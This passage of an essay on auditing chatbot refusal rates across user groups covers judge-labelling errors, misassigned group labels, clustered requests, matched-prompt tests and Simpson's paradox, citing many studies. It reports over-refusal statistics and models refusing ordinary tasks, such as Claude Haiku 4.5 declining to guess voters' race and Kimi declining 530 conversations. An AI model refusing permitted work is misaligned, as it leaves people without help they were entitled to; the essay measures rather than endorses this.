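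A judge can also do much worse than this. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) put survey questions about social values in the Middle East and North Africa to 26 models and used a small model, Gemma-3-4B, as the judge. Three people then read 500 responses that the judge had labelled as refusals and found that 136 of them (27.2%) contained an answer. Typically, the model said that it had no survey data but then gave an estimate.

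The errors were concentrated in models that write long, hedged responses. FANAR-1.9B, an Arabic model, seemed to refuse sensitive questions 20.5 percentage points more often than harmless ones, but after Zahraei and colleagues corrected the labels, the difference was 1.9 points. The average difference across all 26 models fell only from 7.3 to 6.2 points. An auditor who knew only the judge's average error would not have suspected that labeling errors caused nearly all of FANAR-1.9B's gap.

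### Labels for harmful answers

Harmful answers are harder to label than refusals, because a judge has to decide what counts as harm. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, to label the same responses from their 21 models. The judges agreed well on over-refusal, with a correlation of 0.990 between their estimates and a Cohen's kappa of 0.847. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On one benchmark, their labels gave Llama-3.1-8B over-refusal rates of 8.61% and 8.71%.

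For harmful compliance (unsafe answers to toxic prompts), the correlation was only 0.356. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly on responses that mixed help with disclaimers or gave help indirectly.

Disagreement between judges is a serious problem for comparisons between groups. By the first judge's labels, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate ranged from 0.04% for prompts about Muslims to 0.20% for prompts about women, a difference of 0.16 percentage points. Changing the judge moved the overall rate by about one percentage point, roughly six times as much. The ranking of groups might stay the same with a different judge, but an auditor would have to test that.

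The strong result for over-refusal also has limits. A correlation measures whether the judges' estimates rise and fall together, so it would still be 1 if one judge always found twice as many refusals as the other. Kappa would reflect that difference, but neither figure shows whether the errors are the same for each group of users or whether both judges make the same mistakes.

Al Hasan and Biswas's human check doesn't settle the matter. They report that a human reader examined 50 cases in which the judges disagreed, and sided with one judge in 47 and the other in 41. Those numbers cannot both be right, because the reader could agree with only one judge in each case, so the two counts can total at most 50. They say the 50 cases came from the XSTest benchmark, but their table shows perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest.

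Other studies have found that judges err in a consistent direction. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that a judge matched human labels for hate speech 86.4% of the time. It most often erred by labeling harmless text as hateful, and its error rate varied with the model that wrote the text. An audit that used such a judge to count harmful answers would overstate their rate, possibly by different amounts for different groups.

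### When a judge errs more often for one group

If a judge makes the same errors for both groups, it cannot create a gap, but it makes a real one look smaller. Unequal errors are much more dangerous. Suppose the true refusal rate is 5% in both groups and the judge catches 95% of refusals. It also wrongly flags some answers as refusals: 1% of the answers to group A and 4% of the answers to group B. The measured refusal rates are then:

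Group A: 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.7%

Group B: 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 8.55%

With 10,000 requests per group, the chi-squared statistic is about 61 and the p-value about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The association between group and label is real, but the judge's errors cause all of it. The same errors could also reverse a real gap. If the system truly refused group A 7% of the time and group B 5%, the measured rates would be about 7.6% and 8.6%, so group B would wrongly appear to be refused more often.

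Errors could differ in this way if the groups write in different languages or dialects, or tend to ask questions that draw long, hedged answers. *AfriGuard* (2026) compares two refusal detectors on responses in ten African languages. In most of the languages, the standard detector found few refusals of unsafe prompts. The new one found more, possibly because it could process longer responses in full. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a judge that labelled a Hindi response unsafe because it lacked warnings, but labelled the English original safe although it also lacked them. A judge's accuracy can also depend on which groups are being compared. In their study of user names, Eloundou and colleagues found that a model's ratings of harmful stereotypes matched human ratings closely for gender but less closely for race.

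An auditor can correct for these errors by having people label a sample of the responses. The sample gives the judge's sensitivity (the share of true refusals that it catches) and specificity (the share of true answers that it leaves unflagged). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

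For group A, this gives (0.057 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1), which is 5%. For group B, with a specificity of 0.96, it also gives 5%, so the false gap disappears.

The correction works only if the auditor estimates the error rates separately for each group. If we used the average specificity of 0.975 for both, the corrected rates would be about 3.5% and 6.5%, and the gap would grow from 2.85 points to 3.1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that any mismatch between the shared error rates and the true ones passes into the comparison. Dividing by the formula's denominator, which is smaller for worse judges, enlarges the mismatch. Fiedler compared the accuracy of two models, but the same algebra applies to two groups of users. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, a shared correction gave a confident answer in the wrong direction.

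Estimating error rates separately for each group takes more human labelling than most audits carry out. By the sample-size formula given earlier, an auditor would need to check about 420 true answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-flag rates of 1% and 4%. Published checks are often far smaller. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), for instance, validates its automated labels on 50 responses. The labels matched the human majority in 45, and all five errors were answers wrongly flagged as refusals. A check of this size can suggest that errors run in one direction, but it is much too small to show whether they are equally common in two groups.

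### Assigning requests to groups

The most direct way to learn a user's group is to ask, but public chat logs rarely include self-reports. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that users in WildChat, one of the largest public collections, are anonymous. Without self-reports, auditors often infer race or gender from names, sometimes together with location.

Suppose such a tool randomly assigns 20% of each of two equal-sized groups to the other. In the worked table, the true refusal rates were 3.8% for group A and 7.4% for group B. The requests labelled A would now have a refusal rate of 0.8 × 3.8% + 0.2 × 7.4% = 4.52%, and those labelled B would have a rate of 6.68%. The gap shrinks from 3.6 points to 2.16, and the chi-squared statistic falls from 122.6 to about 44. The auditor would need almost three times as many requests to regain the lost power. Random misassignment doesn't create a gap,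 so a significant result is still as credible, but a non-significant result becomes weaker evidence of equal treatment.

Real tools for inferring race make systematic errors. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested several on 19,998 voters in North Carolina who had stated their race. Using surnames alone, one widely used program labelled 82% of Black voters as white and only 16.7% correctly. Adding the racial make-up of each voter's neighbourhood raised the share labelled correctly to 62.8%.

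Pipal and colleagues tested how such errors affect a comparison by using the tools to estimate a gap they already knew. In their sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of white voters were registered Democrats, a difference of 52.9 points. When they treated each tool's best guess as the voter's race, every tool's estimate of this difference was too small, by 36% to 65%. The estimates were even less accurate when they instead weighted each voter by the estimated probabilities of belonging to each group.

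BIRDiE, a method that estimates race and outcome together, came within 3 points of the true gap. It assumes that a person's name has no further connection with the outcome once race and location are known. This assumption is reasonable for party registration but poor for a chatbot that can see the user's name and may respond to it. An audit for unequal treatment partly tests whether the assumption holds.

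When requests on some topics are more likely to be assigned to the wrong group, the measured refusal rates can differ even if the true rates are equal. Suppose a system refuses 2% of ordinary requests and 32% of requests about visas, whoever sends them. Groups A and B, the second of which consists of immigrants, each send 9,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 about visas, so both have a refusal rate of 5%. The operator guesses who is an immigrant from what users write, and guesses correctly except that it puts 300 of group A's visa requests in group B. The measured refusal rate is then about 4.2% for group A and 5.8% for group B.

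There are now 9,700 requests labelled A, of which 404 (4.2%) were refused, and 10,300 labelled B, of which 596 (5.8%) were refused. The chi-squared statistic is nearly 28, although the system treated everyone alike and only 1.5% of the requests are mislabelled. An auditor should therefore never infer a user's group from the requests under test.

Missing group labels can have a similar effect. If group B's users left the ethnicity question blank for half of their visa requests, and the auditor dropped those records, group B's refusal rate would fall from 5% to 3.6%, and group A would appear worse off. The auditor can check for this by calculating the refusal rate for users with no recorded group. If it differs much from the rate for other users, the labels are probably not missing at random.

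Pipal and colleagues found a case of this with one of their tools, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often refused to guess a person's race or answered "Unknown". It labelled about half of the voters, and 89% of those labels were correct. But it answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters. The true difference in average age between white and Black voters was 4.3 years, and Haiku's labels overstated it by 6.0 years. Most of that error came from the voters it left unlabelled. When Pipal and colleagues filled the gaps with another tool's labels, the error almost disappeared for age, but for party registration the combined labels did worse than Haiku's alone.

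### Many requests from one user

The ordinary chi-squared test treats twenty requests from one person as twenty independent observations, but they usually provide less evidence than twenty requests from different people. A nurse who asks a chatbot about drug doses all week may receive many refusals, while a student who wants help with essays may receive none. If a few users like the nurse happen to belong to group B, the group's refusal rate will be high for reasons that have little to do with the group.

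Statisticians measure this dependence with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between the outcomes of two requests from the same user. If each user sends m requests, the variance of a group's refusal rate is larger than it would be with independent requests by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 requests per user and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. An audit of 10,000 requests then provides about as much information as 3,450 independent requests. In its simplest form, the Rao–Scott correction divides the chi-squared statistic by the design effect. A statistic of 6.0 falls to about 2.1, and the p-value rises from 0.014 to 0.15, so the result is no longer significant.

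The design effect is larger when some users send many more requests than others. Suppose half of the users send 2 requests each and the other half send 38. The mean per user is still 20, but the mean weighted by requests is about 36. This raises the design effect to about 4.5 and lowers the statistic to 1.3. An auditor of real logs should use the request-weighted mean for m, because a few people often send a large share of the requests.

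*Who Gets Named* (2026) reports a study of when language models name individual people, based on 20 responses to each of 120 prompts. The intraclass correlation within prompts was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 responses carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. *Who Gets Named* also warns against estimating this correlation from both groups pooled together, because a real gap between the groups then looks like ordinary variation between prompts. In one comparison, the design effect was 3.83 when calculated within groups and 5.35 when pooled, so an auditor who used the pooled figure would have been too quick to dismiss the gap.

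Another solution is to resample by user. The auditor randomly draws as many users as there are in the original data, with replacement, and keeps all of each chosen user's requests. The auditor then recalculates the gap and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is a confidence interval that allows for dependence within users, whatever form it takes. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this method. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula, the clustered standard error, that accounts for the same dependence without simulation.

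Resampling can also account for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) redraws both the scientific papers in its sample and the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity in each of 10,000 rounds. The resulting interval reflects both sources of error, provided that the judge is equally accurate for everything it labels. None of these methods works well when a group has few users, even if they sent many requests, because 2,000 requests from a dozen people still give the auditor evidence about only those people.

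Auditors often don't know which requests came from the same person. In WildChat, a whole office or university may share one scrambled internet address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) therefore excludes addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations. It also found huge spikes in traffic from automated use, in which someone sent many prompts built from identical templates, and one such job could account for most of a group's refusals.

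Repeated attempts can make the refusal rates themselves misleading, which a design effect cannot fix. Suppose each user makes 20 requests and the system refuses one of them. Users in group A give up, while users in group B rephrase the refused request twice and are refused both times. Group A's refusal rate is 5%, and group B's is 3 out of 22, or almost 14%. To avoid this problem, the auditor can count only the first attempt at each task, or count users who received at least one refusal.

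### The same prompt for both groups

Constructed prompts create dependence of another kind. If an auditor sends each template once for group A and once for group B, the two responses form a matched pair. Some templates are so harmful that the system refuses them for everyone, and others are harmless enough that it never does. Suppose 800 templates give these results:

| | Refused for B | Answered for B | Total |
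|---|---|---|---|
| Refused for A | 300 | 15 | 315 |
| Answered for A | 40 | 445 | 485 |
| Total | 340 | 460 | 800 |

An auditor who ignored the matching would compare 315 refusals out of 800 for A (39.4%) with 340 out of 800 for B (42.5%). The chi-squared statistic would be about 1.6, with a p-value of 0.20, which is far from significant.

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, the 55 templates that the system refused for one group and answered for the other. If group made no difference, these should divide about evenly. The statistic is the squared difference between the two discordant counts, divided by their sum:

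(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 11.4

The p-value is about 0.0007. The ordinary test missed the gap because it treated the large differences between templates as random noise. In a matched design those differences affect both groups equally and cancel out.

Ignoring dependence therefore overstates the certainty of a gap when each user's requests all belong to one group, but understates it when each template appears in both groups. An auditor who applied the design effect to matched prompts would understate the certainty even more.

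Matching can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares the sample sizes needed to distinguish between two models that answer the same questions, for 40 pairs of models. The usual formula for unmatched data gave a median of 2.15 times as many questions as McNemar's test needed. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) uses McNemar's test in a refusal audit with 300 pairs of prompts per model. The prompts in each pair differ only in whether they describe the victim as the user's intimate partner.

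When discordant pairs are few, the auditor should use the exact version of the test, which treats each pair as the toss of a fair coin. If the system refused four templates only for B and none only for A, the formula above would give a statistic of 4.0 and a p-value just under 0.05, but the exact p-value would be 0.125. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares prompts for classifying documents, uses the exact test for this reason.

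Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to three or more groups. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses it to compare refusals by successive versions of Claude Opus on the same biology prompts. For k groups the formula is:

Q = (k − 1) × (k × ΣG² − T²) / (k × T − ΣR²)

G is the number of refusals for each group, R is the number of groups for which the system refused each template, and T is the total number of refusals. The auditor compares Q with a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For two groups, Q equals McNemar's statistic. A template that the system refuses for every group, or for none, does not change Q. As with the chi-squared test, the auditor cannot tell from Q which group differs, and has to follow it with McNemar's tests on pairs of groups.

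Both tests assume that the templates are independent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that safety benchmarks often build their prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. If 50 of the 800 templates were rewordings of one request, the auditor should treat them as a cluster. If the auditor sends each template ten times, those ten runs should also be treated as a cluster, because repeating a template does not add new ones.

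### A published audit with matched prompts

Khorramrouz and Levy's study has this matched design, because it puts each of 41 groups into the same 800 malicious templates, making 32,800 prompts for each model. They tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B, and Gemini 1.5 Pro at two filter settings, and classed each response as compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. They ran a separate chi-squared test for each model and each attribute (gender, sexual orientation, nationality and religion).

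Fifteen of the 16 tests were significant, all with p-values below 0.001. The exception was the test for gender in GPT-4o. The main text gives its p-value as 0.087, while the appendix gives a statistic of 10.87 with 8 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.209. The appendix's p-value matches its statistic and degrees of freedom. Both p-values are above 0.05, so the result is not significant either way.

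The chi-squared test treats the 4,000 responses about gender (800 templates for each of five groups) as independent. With matched prompts, this generally understates the evidence for a gap, so the matching is a reason to doubt the one non-significant result but not the 15 significant ones. Khorramrouz and Levy conclude from that one result that GPT-4o shows no refusal bias for gender, but the test may have missed a gap because it ignored the matching, as with the 1.6 in the example above. They could have used Cochran's Q, which accounts for matching, after merging partial refusals with one of the other two classes. They did use a matched test, Friedman's, to compare the length of refusals, and found that the models wrote longer refusals when the target was men than when it was another gender group.

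The labels are more reliable for full refusals than for partial refusals or compliance. A keyword rule identified about 72% of the responses as full refusals. Each model then labelled the rest of its own output, so a comparison between models reflects both how they respond and how strictly they label. Two human annotators checked 500 responses. The method's F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of labels that are correct, was about 98% for full refusals but only about 55% for partial refusals and for compliance. The annotators agreed with each other on fewer than half of the partial refusals.

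The evidence on full refusals is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how often the models complied with or without a disclaimer. But the human check covered only 500 responses across 41 groups, or about 12 per group, which is too few to rule out unequal errors between groups.

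## How different requests create or hide a gap

In the worked table, the system refused 380 of 10,000 requests from group A and 740 of 10,000 from group B. Even if every label is correct and every request is independent, the table does not show what the users asked for.

### The requests behind the worked table

Suppose users make two kinds of request. In both groups, the system refuses 2% of ordinary requests, such as help with a cover letter, and 20% of sensitive ones, such as questions about drug doses. The groups differ only in their prompt mix, the proportion of each kind of request they make. Ordinary requests make up 90% of group A's total and 70% of group B's.

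| | Ordinary requests refused | Sensitive requests refused | All requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 180 of 9,000 (2%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 380 of 10,000 (3.8%) |
| Group B | 140 of 7,000 (2%) | 600 of 3,000 (20%) | 740 of 10,000 (7.4%) |

Chi-squared tests on the ordinary requests alone and on the sensitive requests alone each give a statistic of exactly zero. The pooled test still gives 122.6, because group B sent 2,000 more sensitive requests than group A. An auditor could truthfully report that the system refused group B's requests almost twice as often as group A's, but not that it refused group B more often for the same requests.

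When a system treats two groups alike and there are two kinds of request, the gap is easy to calculate:

gap = difference in the share of sensitive requests × difference in refusal rates between the two kinds

Here the gap is 20% × 18 points, or 3.6 points. If either difference were zero, there would be no gap. The kind of request is therefore a confounder, something associated with a user's group that also affects the outcome.

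Even a tiny difference in prompt mix can matter in a large log. If sensitive requests made up 10% of group A's total and 11% of group B's, their refusal rates would differ by only 0.18 percentage points. An audit with 10,000 requests per group would probably miss this gap. With a million per group, the chi-squared statistic would be about 43, which is overwhelming evidence of an association. Two groups will hardly ever ask for the same things in exactly the same proportions, so a large enough log will almost always produce a significant result, even if who is asking never affects the system's response. More data makes the auditor more certain that the gap exists but doesn't show what caused it.

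### Equal totals from an unequal system

Prompt mix can also hide a gap. Now suppose that group A sends more of the sensitive requests, and that the system refuses group B more often for both kinds:

| | Ordinary requests refused | Sensitive requests refused | All requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 140 of 7,000 (2%) | 600 of 3,000 (20%) | 740 of 10,000 (7.4%) |
| Group B | 450 of 9,000 (5%) | 290 of 1,000 (29%) | 740 of 10,000 (7.4%) |

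The pooled chi-squared statistic is zero and the p-value is 1. Yet the system refuses ordinary requests from group B two and a half times as often as those from group A, and sensitive requests almost one and a half times as often.

The statistic would stay at zero if we multiplied every count by a thousand, so low power does not explain the result. An equivalence test would not help. The 90% interval for the gap runs from about −0.6 to 0.6 percentage points, so the system would pass a test with a margin of one point, and the auditor would have what looks like positive evidence of equal treatment.

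The refusals themselves could help produce a table like this. Kireyev found that a refusal often makes users less likely to send another message. If a system refuses group B's sensitive questions more often, some users in that group may stop asking them. A larger share of the group's prompts will then be ordinary requests, and its overall refusal rate will fall even though the system has not changed.

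### Simpson's paradox

Pooling the requests can even reverse the gap. If group A's figures stay as they are in the last table, but the system refuses 4% of group B's ordinary requests and 25% of its sensitive ones, group B has 610 refusals (6.1%) against group A's 740 (7.4%). The chi-squared statistic is about 13.4, with a p-value of about 0.0003. An auditor would report that the system refuses group A significantly more often, although it refuses group B more often for both kinds of request.

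Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who discussed it in 1951. Many writers also use the name for milder cases, like the first two examples, in which combining the data makes a gap appear or disappear. A group's overall refusal rate is an average of its rates for each kind of request, weighted by the group's prompt mix. When two groups have different prompt mixes, their overall rates are averages with different weights.

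The best-known example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) begins with the figures for all departments combined. The university admitted about 44% of its 8,442 male applicants and 35% of its 4,321 female applicants. The chi-squared statistic was about 111, and the university admitted about 277 fewer women than it would have if it had admitted both sexes at the same rate.

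Individual departments decided whom to admit, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible for the gap. Of the 85 they could test, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, and six significantly fewer men. When they combined the comparisons within departments, they found a small but significant advantage for women. The pooled gap arose because women tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to get into.

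In a refusal audit, the kind of request corresponds to the department in the Berkeley admissions data. Berkeley's applicants named a department on their forms, but an auditor of a chatbot has to decide how to sort requests into kinds.

### Evidence on what groups ask

Prompt mix distorts a real audit more when the groups differ more in what they ask. The largest body of evidence concerns ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automated pipeline to classify a representative sample of conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the number of conversations at 1.5 million.

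The blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025) quotes a finding that users with typically female first names were relatively more likely to ask for writing and practical guidance, while those with typically male first names were more likely to ask for technical help, information, or images.

The differences by education and occupation are easier to judge because figures are available. Work accounted for 37% of messages from users without a bachelor's degree and 48% from those with some graduate education. Adjusting for other characteristics, such as age, roughly halved the differences between education levels, so those characteristics partly explain them. Technical help made up 37% of the work messages from people in computer-related jobs, 16% from those in engineering and science, and about 8% from everyone else. A system with strict cybersecurity rules would probably refuse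 a group with many programmers more often than other groups, even if it had no information about its users.

*Signals individual data* (2026), one of the regular updates OpenAI now publishes, covers messages up to September 2026 and gives the share of messages on each topic that came from users with typically masculine or feminine names. An auditor needs the share of each group's messages that were on each topic. To get it, the auditor multiplies the group's share of the topic's messages by the topic's share of all messages, then divides by the group's share of all messages. Suppose technical help were 10% of all messages, and users with masculine names sent 60% of those but only 48% of messages overall. Technical help would then be 12.5% of their messages and about 7.7% of messages from users with feminine names.

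A group's mix of requests may also depend on how long ago its members signed up. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried by six months after signing up. The number of users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia, so users there may ask for different things partly because more of them are new.

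Names are a crude guide to gender, and OpenAI leaves out users whose names are not typical of either sex. Two other studies asked people their gender. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recorded 8,011 of their conversations with 21 language models. They sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics, and the rest fitted none. For each topic, they used a regression to test whether a participant's gender, age, birth region, ethnicity or religion predicted choosing it. They also allowed for correlation between conversations by the same person.

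Of the resulting coefficients, 11% were significant at the 1% level. Chance alone would produce about 1%, so the groups did differ, although most of the possible differences were too small to detect. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, and participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. The groups also asked about many of the same things. Of the clusters of very similar prompts that Kirk and colleagues examined, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as expected from random sampling.

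Kirk and colleagues faced the confounding problem when they compared which models people preferred. In their example, men might ask more about aliens, and GPT-4 might answer those questions poorly. Men would then seem to dislike GPT-4 in general when they only disliked its answers about aliens.

PRISM does not represent everyday prompt mixes well. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations about their values, two about something controversial and two about anything they liked. These instructions affected the choice of every topic except climate change, and they probably brought out differences that would be rarer in an ordinary log.

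In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied data closer to everyday use. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories, 202,590 conversations in all, and to state their age and gender. They sorted the conversations into the 24 topics of OpenAI's classification and compared men with women in each country. They resampled whole users because conversations from the same user are not independent, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests.

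Seven differences between men and women had 95% intervals that excluded zero, but none survived the correction. One was in Brazil, where the interval put programming's share of conversations 1.5 to 7.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also had an algorithm find topics without a fixed list, and one gender difference in these topics survived, again for programming in Brazil. A difference in the purpose of conversations also survived in India, where coursework made up about 26% of women's conversations and 18% of men's. Across all their comparisons by age and gender, four of the 21 differences with intervals excluding zero survived.

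This is weak evidence that men and women have the same prompt mix. The sample includes many conversations but few people, with only 50 women from Pakistan. In Pakistan, the share of conversations about coursework was 12 percentage points higher for women than for men. This gap is wider than India's, but the interval runs from 3 points lower to 26 points higher. If the share of sensitive requests in the first example differed by 12 points, refusal rates would differ by about 2.2 points. Differences of this size remain possible for some groups.

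The countries differed more visibly. Health accounted for 17.3% of conversations in Brazil and 10.1% in India, while finance and earning money made up 17.7% in India and 3.3% in Nigeria. Religion was a distinct theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan. All the participants did paid online tasks, and the four samples differ in age and gender, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella caution that these figures may reflect who took part as much as where they live.

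Broad categories can also make two groups' mixes of requests look more alike than they are. As Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out, OpenAI's largest category, "practical guidance", can include both a question about symptoms and one about religious practice. Two groups could devote the same share of their conversations to practical guidance while one asked far more questions that a system tends to refuse. In a refusal audit, a list of subjects is therefore only a rough substitute for measuring how often each group makes requests that the system is likely to refuse.

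### From topic to answer

A difference in topics matters only if the topic changes what the system does. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) followed the path from a user's group, through the topic of conversation, to a model's advice.

The researchers started with real conversations from two datasets whose participants had stated their own demographics: PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset. From the second, they took 26,521 conversations with 1,220 people in India and the United States. They added questions on government benefits, medical care, law, politics and salaries to the end of each conversation, with 50 questions in each area. For example, a user might ask whether to treat a sleep problem at home instead of seeing a doctor. Three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B, answered yes or no, or named a salary in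 dollars. Since the questions were the same for everyone, any difference in the answers came from the earlier conversation.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tested whether the answers differed between groups, and found significant differences at the 1% level in 136 of 240 combinations of model, dataset, subject area and demographic characteristic. Their test, a one-way analysis of variance, treats conversations as independent. But each participant in the second dataset contributed about 22 conversations on average, so a few people could account for some of the significant results.

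The differences were small. Where they were statistically significant, the recommended salaries for the two groups furthest apart differed by $342 on average and $883 at most, while the recommended salary could vary by as much as $20,000 from one conversation to another. For the yes-or-no questions, the largest difference was 4.9 percentage points.

To compare the influence of topic and group, they took pairs of PRISM users and calculated how much the advice differed within each pair. Gemma's salary recommendations differed on average by these amounts:

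| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,483 | $1,677 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two users from the same group who discussed the same topic received recommendations that differed by $1,483 on average. A change of topic adds $173 to $194 to that difference, and a change of group adds $4 to $25, so neither group nor broad topic explains most of the variation.

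Some effects of topic were easy to understand. Llama suggested higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job searches. Younger users talked more often about looking for work, which helps explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. This is the same mechanism as in the first example, but in real conversations. Other effects seem arbitrary. The models were more likely to tell users to see a doctor after conversations about pets, which were more common among users in Europe and the Americas.

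A model could also have worked out who the user was and adjusted its advice. To test how feasible this was, Neplenbroek and colleagues asked a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven characteristics of the PRISM participants from their conversations. It did better than always guessing the largest group only for gender and English proficiency. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of Gemma and Llama. The best probes reached an F1 score of about 0.7 when choosing between two equally common groups, where random guessing would give about 0.5. The conversations therefore contained a little information about the users' groups. This makes it less likely that guesses about identity drove the advice, but does not rule it out.

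Kimi also declined to respond to 530 of the 8,011 conversations, generally when they were about controversial topics. So in PRISM, the groups differed in how often they raised certain controversial subjects, and at least one model refused more often when such subjects came up. Those are the two conditions for prompt mix to produce a gap in refusal rates, although Kimi's task was to guess who the users were, not to answer them.

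Finally, Neplenbroek and colleagues estimated how much of the groups' influence on the advice disappeared once the analysis included topic. They fitted regression models with and without topic, and recorded the median change in the weight given to demographic features. The weight fell by an average of 15.1% across 30 combinations of model, dataset and subject area, with individual results ranging from a fall of 41.7% to a rise of 11.8%.

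Most of the groups' influence therefore remained after the analysis controlled for topic. Some of it may come from differences within each topic, since PRISM has only 22, or from features of the writing that the regression did not measure. Some could also come from the models responding to signs of the user's identity, which a regression cannot separate from the other possible causes.

The figure of 15% is also hard to interpret as the share of group differences that passes through topic. In the published figures, the average fall was about 9% in PRISM and 21% in the Community Alignment Dataset. One would expect the larger fall in PRISM, because its participants chose what to talk about, so topic could act as a stand-in for group. In the Community Alignment Dataset, the researchers who collected the data randomly assigned most of the opening prompts, so topic and group should have had little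 connection. Part of the fall may reflect chance imbalances or the regression method, which shrinks the weights of all features together.

There is some further evidence that topic plays a role. When Neplenbroek and colleagues instructed Llama and Qwen not to give advice biased toward or against any group, the number of significant differences fell from 16 to 9 on political questions and from 15 to 14 on benefits, but stayed at 18 on salaries. An instruction to ignore people's identity would do little to reduce the salary differences if they come mostly from what people had been talking about.

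The study measured advice that models could give only as a yes, a no or a number, so its results don't directly show how often they would have refused to answer. "Topic" in the study also meant the topic of the earlier conversation. In a refusal audit, it usually means the topic of the request itself, which probably has a much stronger effect. For example, a model is more likely to refuse a question about explosives than a question about salaries that follows a chat about explosives.

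### The case for reporting the pooled rate

The pooled rate is useful because it measures the burden each group bears, whatever the cause. In the first example, the system refused 7.4% of group B's requests and 3.8% of group A's. Neplenbroek and colleagues similarly argue that disparities that arise from differences in topic still "produce real differences in the advice delivered to different groups".

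Users are affected by refusals of the questions they actually ask. Suppose group B has more people with chronic illnesses, who ask about medication every week, and the system refuses these questions from either group. If the questions are harmless, the system serves group B worse, even though a comparison of like requests would show no difference.

The pooled gap can also draw attention to a rule that the developer could change. If the system refused 10% of sensitive requests instead of 20%, group A's overall refusal rate would fall from 3.8% to 2.8% and group B's from 7.4% to 4.4%. The gap would shrink from 3.6 percentage points to 1.6, even though the system treated similar requests the same way before and after the change. A developer who compared only similar requests would have no reason to think the rule affected one group more.

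Bickel and colleagues took a similar view of Berkeley. They concluded that the admissions committees were fair on the whole, but they still saw the pooled gap as evidence of a problem outside the committees' decisions. In their account, upbringing and schooling had steered women toward crowded and poorly funded fields.

The argument from burden is strongest when the refusals are mistakes. If group B's additional refusals were all for requests to write malware, few people would call them an unfair burden. An auditor who uses a pooled rate to show burden should therefore also report how much of it is over-refusal. In the first example, group B's higher figure would be better evidence of an unfair burden if most of the 600 refused sensitive requests were harmless than if most were dangerous.

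A pooled rate also depends on both the system and its users at a particular time. If group B began to ask the same questions as group A, the gap would vanish without any change to the system. If a company finds that its gap has changed since last year, the cause may be a change in its customers.

Burden can also mean refusals per person rather than refusals per request. If each member of group A sends 20 requests a week and each member of group B sends 10, a member of group A will receive about 0.76 refusals a week and a member of group B about 0.74. The burden per person is almost equal, even though group B's refusal rate is nearly twice as high. An auditor who relies on this argument has to say which burden they mean, and whether the law would count either kind is a separate question.

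Two groups can have the same pooled refusal rate and still get unequal service. In the second example, both groups have a pooled rate of 7.4%, but group B is more likely than group A to be refused on both ordinary and sensitive questions.

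## Tests that compare like requests

A stratified test compares the groups within each kind of request and then combines the comparisons. The auditor needs each request's group, its outcome, and a label for what the user asked. The result depends heavily on how good those labels are.

### The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test

The standard stratified test for counts is the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test. The pooled chi-squared statistic was zero in the example where the system refused 7.4% of each group's requests overall but refused group B more often for both ordinary and sensitive requests.

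The auditor makes a separate two-by-two table for each kind of request, or stratum. Within each stratum, the auditor calculates how many of group B's requests the system would have refused if it had refused both groups at the same rate:

expected = group B's requests × refusals / all requests

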